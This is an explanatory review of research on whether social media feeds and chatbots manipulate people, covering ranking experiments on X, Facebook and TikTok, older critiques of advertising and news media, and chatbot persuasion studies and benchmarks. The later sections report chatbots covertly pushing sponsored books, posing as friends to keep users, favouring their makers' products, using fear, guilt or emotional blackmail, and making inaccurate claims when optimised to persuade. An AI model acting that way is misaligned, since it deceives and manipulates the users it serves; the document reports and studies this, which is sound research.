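The dispute affects the findings about attitudes less directly. The average participant answered the attitude questions around the time of the election, when the emergency changes had had little time to affect those attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues argue that some of the other results might still change if someone repeated the study under normal ranking. They also cite Facebook employees who said the company later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth.

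### Switching X's ranking on and off

Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had used the ranked feed for years, so the experiment could test only the effect of removing it. A new study on X could test the effect of adding it, because X users in 2023 could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the study's participants had chosen the chronological one.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks that summer on a feed chosen at random. Of these users, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

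| Outcome | Ranking switched on (SD) | Ranking switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
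| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |
| Low well-being | +0.03, not significant | +0.01, not significant |

Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. An index of all the political questions rose by an estimated 0.02 SD, whereas a full reversal would have lowered it by about 0.12 SD.

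The researchers attribute this difference to the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched (95% interval 3 to 16).

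Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it introduced. If this explanation is right, Guess and colleagues could have found no effect on attitudes even if Facebook's ranking had influenced people when they first used it.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to ranked posts. In the study, they were older and better educated than the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. The evidence on posts in people's feeds at the end of the study also comes from only 599 participants. The political direction of the effect was observed on X in mid-2023, so it may not apply to other platforms or to X today.

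### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two existing feeds changes many kinds of content at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, isolated one of them. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered posts on X without the company's help. It scanned for political posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

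The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and involved 1,256 people. The extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. Control groups saw their feeds in the usual order. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

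This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility, because the effect appeared in both directions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of X's own ranking, because the researchers chose how far to move the posts, and X might promote them more or less than that. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warned against generalising from the most heated part of an election campaign and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

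### Five alternative rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last and whether less divisive feeds would reduce engagement. Its organisers invited other researchers to propose new ranking methods, and an expert panel judged the entries. Three winning methods and two chosen by the organisers then ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The study included 9,386 Americans, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

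In the table, polarisation is an index combining the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. Experience is an index of survey answers about whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen something harmful. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the feed | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
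|---|---|---|---|
| Raise compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Raise such posts and lower insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add news from varied, reliable sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

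Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. On the thermometer, the drop was 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues compare to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. That comparison is shaky because the interval for the 1.5-point drop runs from a drop of 3 points to roughly no change. The estimates for individual methods also overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish which works best.

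The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, publishing the list before they began. Apart from polarisation, only reported experiences and time spent changed significantly when they combined the five methods. They found no significant effect on support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, political knowledge or well-being. Even the feeds with added news did not make people better at telling real headlines from false ones.

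Users' experiences got slightly worse on average, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for two methods, adding news and adding posts that defied stereotypes. Both inserted material from accounts people did not follow, and news can be unpleasant to read. A feed can therefore reduce hostility between parties while making its users like it less.

The results on time spent are the most relevant to companies. According to the main estimates, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X was about a tenth of the roughly three minutes a day that participants averaged there on their computers. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform could become less divisive without losing engagement, and that X's own ranking may not be the best for keeping people there.

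That conclusion needs some caution, because the main estimates of time spent should cover all five methods in the table but are almost identical to those for the first two combined. A simple average of the five effects on X is only 0.13 minutes. Total time across the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, though this could be due to chance. The effects also varied in direction, as replacing political posts with ones for both parties made people use X less.

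About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final one. The people who stayed were similar across groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but they may not resemble ordinary users. The extension also did not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a change that included phones could have a larger effect.

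### Lists that learn from clicks

None of these studies isolates the feedback between a ranking and its users. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to study this feedback. Participants saw a ranked list of up to ten articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, the site's equivalent of liking or sharing. Their choices changed the ranking for the next reader.

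A first experiment measured how people behave. They clicked more on articles near the top and on articles that matched their politics, and people with extreme views highlighted more often than moderates. The researchers put these tendencies into a simulation in which an article gains popularity with each click:

points for an ordinary click = 1

points for a highlighted click = 1 + η

Here η is the extra reward for active engagement, and λ controls how far the list is personalised. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when it is 1, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have a ranking based only on clicks from their own group.

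In an invented example, 60 moderate left-wing readers click on a moderate article without highlighting it, and one far-left reader clicks on a more extreme article and highlights it. If η is 0, the moderate article leads by 60 points to 1. If η is 100, the highest value the researchers studied, the extreme article leads by 101 to 60. Moderate left-wing readers then see the extreme article first, and some click on it because it is at the top. If λ is 1, clicks by readers in the centre or on the right can't lower its rank.

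A second experiment compared a neutral list with one that combined strong personalisation and a strong reward for highlights. With the second list, readers chose more extreme articles, and the choices of left-wing and right-wing readers moved further apart. The experiment changed both settings together, so it does not show how much each contributed, although the researchers varied them separately in simulations.

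The reward for highlights resembles X's 2023 weights, which counted a predicted reply far more than a predicted like. The experiment supports the idea that such weights let the most active users influence what everyone else sees. However, D'Ignazi and colleagues measured which news people clicked on, not whether it changed their opinions.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Reading or watching more extreme material may have little immediate effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly one side of an issue, and "rabbit holes", in which the videos become more extreme.

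In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants could choose what to watch, and they watched for an average of 23 minutes. Making the recommendations more partisan had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This is strong evidence that half an hour of slanted recommendations does not radicalise the average viewer. It does not rule out an effect on a small group of susceptible viewers, or one that builds up over months.

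### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Replacing Facebook's ranking reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, so any effects on attitudes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and his co-authors moved hostile posts and left most other content alone. The expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks the results are mixed because changing how much people see from each side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The experiment by Stray and colleagues only partly fits this explanation. Reducing insults and outrage worked, but so did adding news, which left hostile posts in the feed.

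The longer of two experiments did not produce a larger effect. Ten days of reranking on X changed the thermometer gap or ratings by about two points, while six months of milder changes on three platforms moved the gap by about 1.5. The shorter study probably changed what each person saw by more, because its participants saw a lot of politics. In the longer one, many participants barely used X on a computer. When the researchers analysed only people who had stayed away from X before the study, the fall in polarisation was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. That smaller sample is not enough to establish whether X was responsible, but results from heavy users of a political platform may not apply to other people.

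Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. In the study of X's own ranking, opinions about investigations and the war shifted, but feelings about the parties (affective polarisation) did not. People may have held those feelings for decades, whereas a news story can be only weeks old. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about affective polarisation, as some earlier work mainly did, they would have found no political effect.

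Participants in the six-month study were asked about their well-being over the previous two weeks, and the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.003 SD, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.03). This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that people felt angrier just after reading ranked tweets, since brief anger may not affect how people describe the past two weeks. Stray and colleagues also placed questions in people's feeds about whether reading the feed had caused anger, sadness or disgust, but received too few answers for a useful estimate.

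Finally, participants enter each experiment with habits, interests and followed accounts that they may have acquired through a ranked feed since joining the platform, and removing the ranking does not remove these. The experiments also change only the participants' own feeds, while their friends and the publishers they read behave as before.

### Influence without proof of manipulation

These experiments show that feeds can influence people, but not that they manipulate them, because none tested whether a feed exploited or bypassed people's judgement or self-control. Some of the findings are closer to manipulation than others.

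The shift in political opinions on X is influence. Participants chose to follow the activists whose posts they read, and some may have found the arguments convincing. If participants did not know that the ranking favoured conservative posts, the influence was partly covert, but the researchers did not measure what participants knew. A further experiment could tell some users about the slant and check whether their opinions still shifted.

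Hostile posts raise more suspicion of manipulation because anger can keep people from reflecting. But people may also judge the other party more harshly because they learned something true about it from a post. The feeling thermometer, which measures how warmly people feel toward the party, can't distinguish between these cases.

The extra time people spend on ranked feeds could come from better posts or weaker self-control. Allcott and colleagues let people set their own limits, but none of these experiments did, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% fall in Facebook use was time people were glad not to spend there.

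The clicks on the experimental news site come closest to showing manipulation. Other people's highlights had put an extreme article at the top of the list, and some readers chose it because of its position, not because it suited them better. But starting at the top of a list is also a sensible way to save time if the order is usually helpful.

The clearest case of deliberate influence came from Stray and his co-authors, who wanted to reduce hostility. They told participants to expect small changes to their feeds, but not which ranking they had. The changes were intentional and partly covert, which satisfies two of the three conditions that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum set for manipulation. Whether the changes met the third depends on how they worked. Calmer posts might have given participants a fairer picture of their opponents, or might have influenced their feelings without informing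 them.

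## How this differs from the power of mass media and advertising

Critics accused advertisers, newspapers and broadcasters of manipulating the public long before recommender systems existed. Some described deliberate schemes, and others influence that nobody had to plan. Their theories help show which features of feeds and chatbots are new.

### Hidden persuaders, created wants and filtered news

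Vance Packard's 1957 bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* described deliberate manipulation. American companies were hiring psychologists to learn why people bought things, and using the answers to influence them "beneath our level of awareness". In one experiment, a research institute gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes. The housewives complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the detergent in the blue box left clothes dirty, but praised the detergent in the blue and yellow box. At one large advertising agency, psychologists were looking for ways to identify anxious or passive people and aim messages at them.

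Packard conceded that most people in advertising did a straightforward job and that the new techniques were imprecise. Much of his evidence came from the research firms that sold these techniques, and those firms had an interest in making the techniques sound powerful.

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that economists cannot justify rising production by the wants it satisfies if production also creates those wants. Companies create wants actively through advertising. Wants also spread passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, so a man who buys a new car may make others want one without meaning to. A feed that creates a taste in its users and then satisfies it raises the same problem, because their engagement is poor evidence that they are better off.

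Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make novels worthless. His objection applies to feeds too, since a taste isn't suspect merely because a feed introduced it.

In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky (1988) argued that five "filters" gave American news a slant that suited business and government: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaints and anticommunism. They illustrated the advertising filter with the *Daily Herald*, a left-wing British newspaper that closed in the 1960s. In its last year it had 4.7 million readers, almost twice as many as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined. It had 8.1% of national daily circulation but only 3.5% of the advertising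 revenue, because its mostly working-class readers had less to spend. Some companies refuse to advertise in media whose politics they dislike, but the *Herald* could have failed even if none had.

American television networks also optimised for engagement, but with slower tools. Each percentage point of audience was worth $80 million to $100 million a year in advertising, so networks tried to keep viewers watching from one programme to the next, which they called "flow", and avoided serious documentaries that made people change channel.

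Herman (2008), in *The Propaganda Model*, called the media system "decentralized and nonconspiratorial" and dismissed intent as "an unmeasurable red herring". Readers get the same slanted story whether journalists believe it or know it is false. Daniel Hallin, a communications scholar, objected that the theory did not account for journalists' professional standards. Herman answered that those standards, such as relying on official sources, often served the owners. He also stressed that the theory describes how the media behave, not whether the public believes them. The public often didn't, for example over the morality of the Vietnam War. The theory therefore explains how a slant can arise without a plan, but does not measure its effect.

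### Why a company need not understand the bias it exploits

A company can also exploit a weakness in its customers without ever noticing it. Hanson and Kysar (1999) explained how in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*. They started from psychologists' findings that people misjudge risks in predictable ways. In research they cite, 97% of consumers thought they were at least average at avoiding accidents with bicycles or power mowers.

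Other legal scholars had debated whether consumers generally overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Hanson and Kysar thought the answer mattered little, because companies can change how dangerous a product seems. People will pay more for a product they think is safe, so companies gain from anything that makes it look safer than it is.

Suppose three companies sell the same mower, and each chooses an advert on a hunch. One shows a happy family on a lawn, another lists the mower's features, and the third explains how to avoid injury. If the family advert sells the most mowers, the other two companies copy it or fail. A few years later, every advert makes mowing look harmless, even though nobody in the industry has read any psychology. Hanson and Kysar write that the market will reach this state "whether by design or not", and they expect adverts to exploit even biases that psychologists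 have not yet discovered.

Hanson and Kysar call this outcome inevitable, which is too strong. A rival could win customers by pointing out the danger, and they decline to predict which biases companies will exploit. The evidence in their companion article comes from supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all, the cigarette industry. But cigarette companies had decades of sophisticated marketing behind them, so they illustrate deliberate manipulation better than unwitting manipulation.

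Akerlof and Shiller's idea of a phishing equilibrium, published 16 years later, rests on similar reasoning. Manipulation without a conspiracy is therefore an old idea, and the lack of a plan does not distinguish feeds and chatbots from earlier media and advertising.

### Who chooses the message and how fast the response comes back

Calo (2014) argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* that Hanson and Kysar's theory needed updating for markets that operate through technology, where companies can study their customers closely. An older trick, such as charging $9.99 instead of $10, is the same for every customer.

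In the older media, a person usually chose the message. An editor who printed a lurid story had normally read it and could have refused to run it. No editor picked the depressive videos that TikTok showed to the child's account in Amnesty International's research. People at TikTok choose what the system optimises for, as television executives chose their ratings targets, but nobody has to judge whether a particular video suits a particular viewer. This difference in kind removes the safeguard Hallin had in mind, because the professional standards that can restrain an editor have no effect on a ranking model.

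Recommender systems get feedback faster than mass media and advertisers do, but that is a difference of degree. In the early 1950s Chrysler decided, partly because of surveys, that Americans wanted smaller cars. Its market share fell from 26% in 1952 to about 13% in 1954, so it made its cars longer and lower, and it regained much of the lost share in 1955. Chrysler had taken about three years to learn what buyers wanted. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that YouTube's automated system runs 100 experiments a week. At that rate, Google could run more than 15,000 in three years.

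Mail-order companies in the 1920s already tested adverts by comparing how many coupons readers returned from each. But because the process that Hanson and Kysar describe depends on trying things and keeping what sells, a company that can do this thousands of times is more likely to come across a weakness that nobody was looking for.

### Personal messages and conversation

The advertising agencies Packard described already hoped to reach anxious people separately, and by the 1980s the television network CBS was offering advertisers profiles of its audiences based on the products they used. But everyone watching a programme still saw the same thing. A feed can differ for every user, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users encouraged harmful wishes only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. This is a difference of degree, from a few large groups to many small ones.

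A chatbot can also reply when someone doubts what it says, which a newspaper or television advert cannot do. Salespeople can reply too, so chatbots differ from them only in degree, but no company could afford to have a salesperson available to every customer at any hour.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much the conversation matters by asking 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately participants could name the books the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

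| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

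Moving the sponsored books into a chat made little difference unless the chatbot recommended them. The chatbot's success rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and when the researchers offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, those the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely as others to keep it. After participants learned which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. The researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, so the experiment shows that chatbots can do this but does not test whether they would learn to do it by themselves.

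### What outsiders can see and whom they can hold responsible

Herman and Chomsky could check their theory because newspapers and broadcasts were public, and anyone else can check the same coverage. They found that American media condemned the Polish government's crackdown on the Solidarity trade union in the early 1980s but paid little attention to an equally brutal one in Turkey, whose military government was anticommunist.

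Nobody outside the company could make the same comparison for a chatbot that recommends one book to you and another to your neighbour. Each customer sees only their own conversation, and most participants in the book experiment did not notice the bias even there. This makes chatbots different in kind from mass media. A door-to-door salesman's pitch was just as private, but nobody recorded it. A chatbot company can store every conversation, so the evidence may exist even though outsiders can't see it.

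Responsibility is also harder to assign. An advertiser in the 1950s approved text its agency had written, and both knew what it said. With Meta's advertising tool, a model trained on clicks suggests the text and the advertiser accepts it. If the text misleads someone, the advertiser can say Meta's model wrote it, and Meta can say the advertiser approved it. A feed also involves the person who posted the item.

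This is a difference of degree, because large organisations have always divided responsibility and the law has ways to deal with that. Hanson and Kysar favoured enterprise liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause even if no one was at fault. In KGM's case, the Los Angeles jury divided the compensation between Meta and YouTube.

### How much the older media changed people's minds

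Early research suggested that persuasion by the mass media was weak, and differences in method matter less if persuasion rarely works. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Few of them changed sides. Newspapers and radio mostly strengthened the leanings people already had, and many voters were influenced more by people they knew.

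Later studies could measure smaller effects. Fox News reached some American towns before the 2000 presidential election and others only afterwards. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared the two groups of towns and estimated that the channel had raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is a small shift, but the election was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

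Political campaigns seem to have even less effect. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other campaign contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of the message or the audience. Fox News had a larger effect, possibly because its viewers could watch it every day for years.

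Many companies can't tell whether their advertising works. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large experiments with online adverts. Sales vary so much from person to person that the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. The same data could fit a company losing half its money or making a 50% profit. Bradley Shapiro and colleagues studied television advertising for 288 consumer brands and found that spending a little more would have lost money for more than 80% of them.

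This difficulty affects engagement optimisation much less. A feed's operator sees within seconds whether someone kept watching, and can learn from millions of these observations. A company can therefore become very good at holding attention even when neither it nor its critics can tell whether it has changed anyone's mind.

### What experiments with chatbots have found

Chatbots have produced much larger effects on people who talk to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, agreement moved by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive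 conversation. In two direct comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people retained about 36% to 42% of the original change.

Personalisation added surprisingly little persuasive effect, averaging 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers gave models people's initial views and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be persuasive. The result weakens the fear that a chatbot will win arguments by finding each person's psychological weak spot. It doesn't cover a chatbot that has talked with someone for months, or one that uses personal details to decide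 whom to approach.

The experiments also had an unplanned effect on accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, much as Chai's had predicted whether users would write back. Choosing the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers hadn't asked these models for falsehoods, and the falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that persuade by making many claims may get more of them wrong.

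Chatbots can also be more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more, and in a later study they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The models wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

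After five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of these figures should be compared directly with the Fox News estimate. It measured votes across whole towns, including people who never watched the channel, while the chatbot studies measured opinions among people paid to take part. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations.

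### Exaggerated claims, repeated effects and lost time

Sceptics such as the writer Cory Doctorow argue that critics of technology companies have believed the companies' own sales pitch. A platform that sells advertising wants its customers to think it can change people's minds, and critics who warn of mind control repeat that claim. The same criticism could be made of Packard, who relied on persuasion experts to judge how well persuasion worked. The advertising and campaign studies support the sceptics, as does the small effect of personalisation.

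One reply is that effects on behaviour matter as well as effects on opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was close to zero. Emphasising facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a researcher who measured only opinions could miss a system that gets people to act on views they already hold. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the paper does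 not establish that chatbots could change more demanding behaviour.

Small effects can also build up. Suppose a daily news feed moves a reader's opinion by 0.1 points, too little for most experiments to detect, and 99% of any accumulated shift survives to the next day. If the feed always pushes the same way, the total approaches:

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points

If only half of the shift survives each day, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. Nobody has measured these rates for a real feed, and readers may become harder to persuade or encounter opposing views elsewhere. The example shows why a null result from one brief exposure is inconclusive, but it is not evidence that the larger shift occurs.

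Repetition also makes the ranking system more important than the wording of any one message. According to the researchers who ran the debating experiment, how often people see a message varies far more across digital content than how persuasive it is. The number of people who see a message, which a feed controls, can therefore matter more than how well it is argued.

The loss of time doesn't depend on persuasion. Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used their apps for 22 minutes less a day when they could set their own limits, which would be about 134 hours over a year. Television took up people's evenings too, so this is a difference of degree. But a network had to hold a whole audience with one schedule, whereas a feed can be tailored to keep one particular person watching.

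## How to detect manipulation by a single system

How researchers can check a feed or chatbot for manipulation depends on their access to it. Outsiders can run accounts themselves or ask people to share what they see, and anyone can question a chatbot. Only the company can compare large groups of users or look up why one version of its software replaced another. These methods measure something close to manipulation, such as what a feed shows, what a chatbot writes or how people's opinions change, so researchers still have to infer whether the system exploited or bypassed a person's judgement.

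### Test accounts, donated data and browser tools

A test account, or sock puppet, is operated by software as if it were a person. The researcher decides what the account likes and records what the feed shows it. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the advantage of this method is that users' own activity does not obscure what the algorithm does.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 such accounts. Each simulated a user interested in flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or American politics, usually with a view on one side, and most of these users also liked cooking, the neutral topic. For every video, the language model GPT-4.1 read the title, description and transcript, then judged whether the simulated user would be interested. If so, the account watched to the end,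 liked the video and bookmarked it, and if not, it moved on to the next video.

TikTok showed the accounts more than 80,000 different videos. It adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking than to most of the divisive topics, and on vaccines and climate change it drifted towards neutral videos. With American politics, however, the feed reinforced the interest and drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier audits had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the difference. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of such work.

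Test accounts can also support a controlled experiment. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, gave accounts on TikTok's phone app an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then cloned each account by replaying its viewing history on new accounts. TikTok treated the clones alike, so later differences came from what the researchers did with them. Over the next 200 videos, the researchers had some clones skip videos on the topic and others mark them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how much of the topic TikTok showed, and the button usually worked better, although users can reach it only through the share menu or a long press. When the researchers had some clones start watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness.

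Someone who has deliberately gone back to watching cooking videos would welcome more of them, but someone who is trying to give up betting and watches one betting video in a weak moment would not want more. An audit that uses test accounts can show what a feed recommends, but it can't show how the feed affects a person, because a test account has no self-control for the feed to weaken.

Real people have the history of use that test accounts lack. They can install a browser extension that copies their feed, as participants did for Milli and colleagues, or donate their records. Researchers can then see what the system showed each person and ask whether that person wanted it. But extensions usually miss phone apps, and people who are ashamed of how they use an app may be the least likely to volunteer. Donated records also can't show what the same person would have done with a different feed.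 To learn that, researchers need an experiment or access to the platform's own data.

### Benchmarks of manipulative replies

Chatbots are easier to test, because a researcher can send the same messages to many of them and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, such as favouring the company's own products or posing as a friend to keep the user. The 14 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations. The rate was 77% for posing as a friend and 13% for sycophancy.

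Those rates describe how models respond to provocation, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. Replies alone can't establish that, since a model may learn this favouritism in training without anyone intending it.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers looked for casual opening messages where ChatGPT's reply broke one of their rules, such as those against claiming feelings or prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for. About a third of the 969 messages in the final test are unaltered, and the rest are rewritten versions of similar ones.

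Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, the lowest rate among 26 models. Grok-3, released 19 months earlier, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on general ability tests but broke the rules more often (28.6% and 19.2%). A company can therefore reduce this behaviour quickly, but making models more capable doesn't by itself eliminate it.

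These rates, too, are higher than a typical user would see, because the test includes only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. Huang and colleagues add that a broken rule indicates risk but doesn't prove that a user was harmed.

Some manipulation develops over several messages. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 situations in which a user with particular weaknesses talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal. They scored 13 models on 15 strategies, including false urgency, invented authority and emotional blackmail. Users kept less to their own judgement when talking to models with higher total scores (a correlation of −0.89). However, GPT-4o played the user and a version of the same model scored the conversations, so this is not strong evidence that manipulative replies work on people.

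*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether a model that manipulates in one setting also does so in others. The study put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, such as bargaining, sales and debates. In the first five settings, the rankings of models from most to least manipulative had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

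A correlation based on six models is very imprecise, but a stable tendency to manipulate should have made most of the ten comparisons clearly positive, whereas four were negative. The causes also varied by setting, with penalties for lying mattering most in bargaining and product quality mattering most in sales. A company that tested its sales chatbot only on good products could miss most of the manipulation.

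### Whether manipulative replies change people

In the largest test on real people, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for their views on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some participants then read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other to pursue the same goal without deceiving participants.

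In the policy conversations, the instructed version used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, but the two did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, became surer of their view, agreed to sign a petition or gave money. Both did better than the cards on most of these outcomes. In the conversations about investments and supplements, the instructed version had a larger effect on some outcomes but not on others.

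The results also varied by tactic. People were more likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it disparaged other groups, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, so the model may, for example, have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

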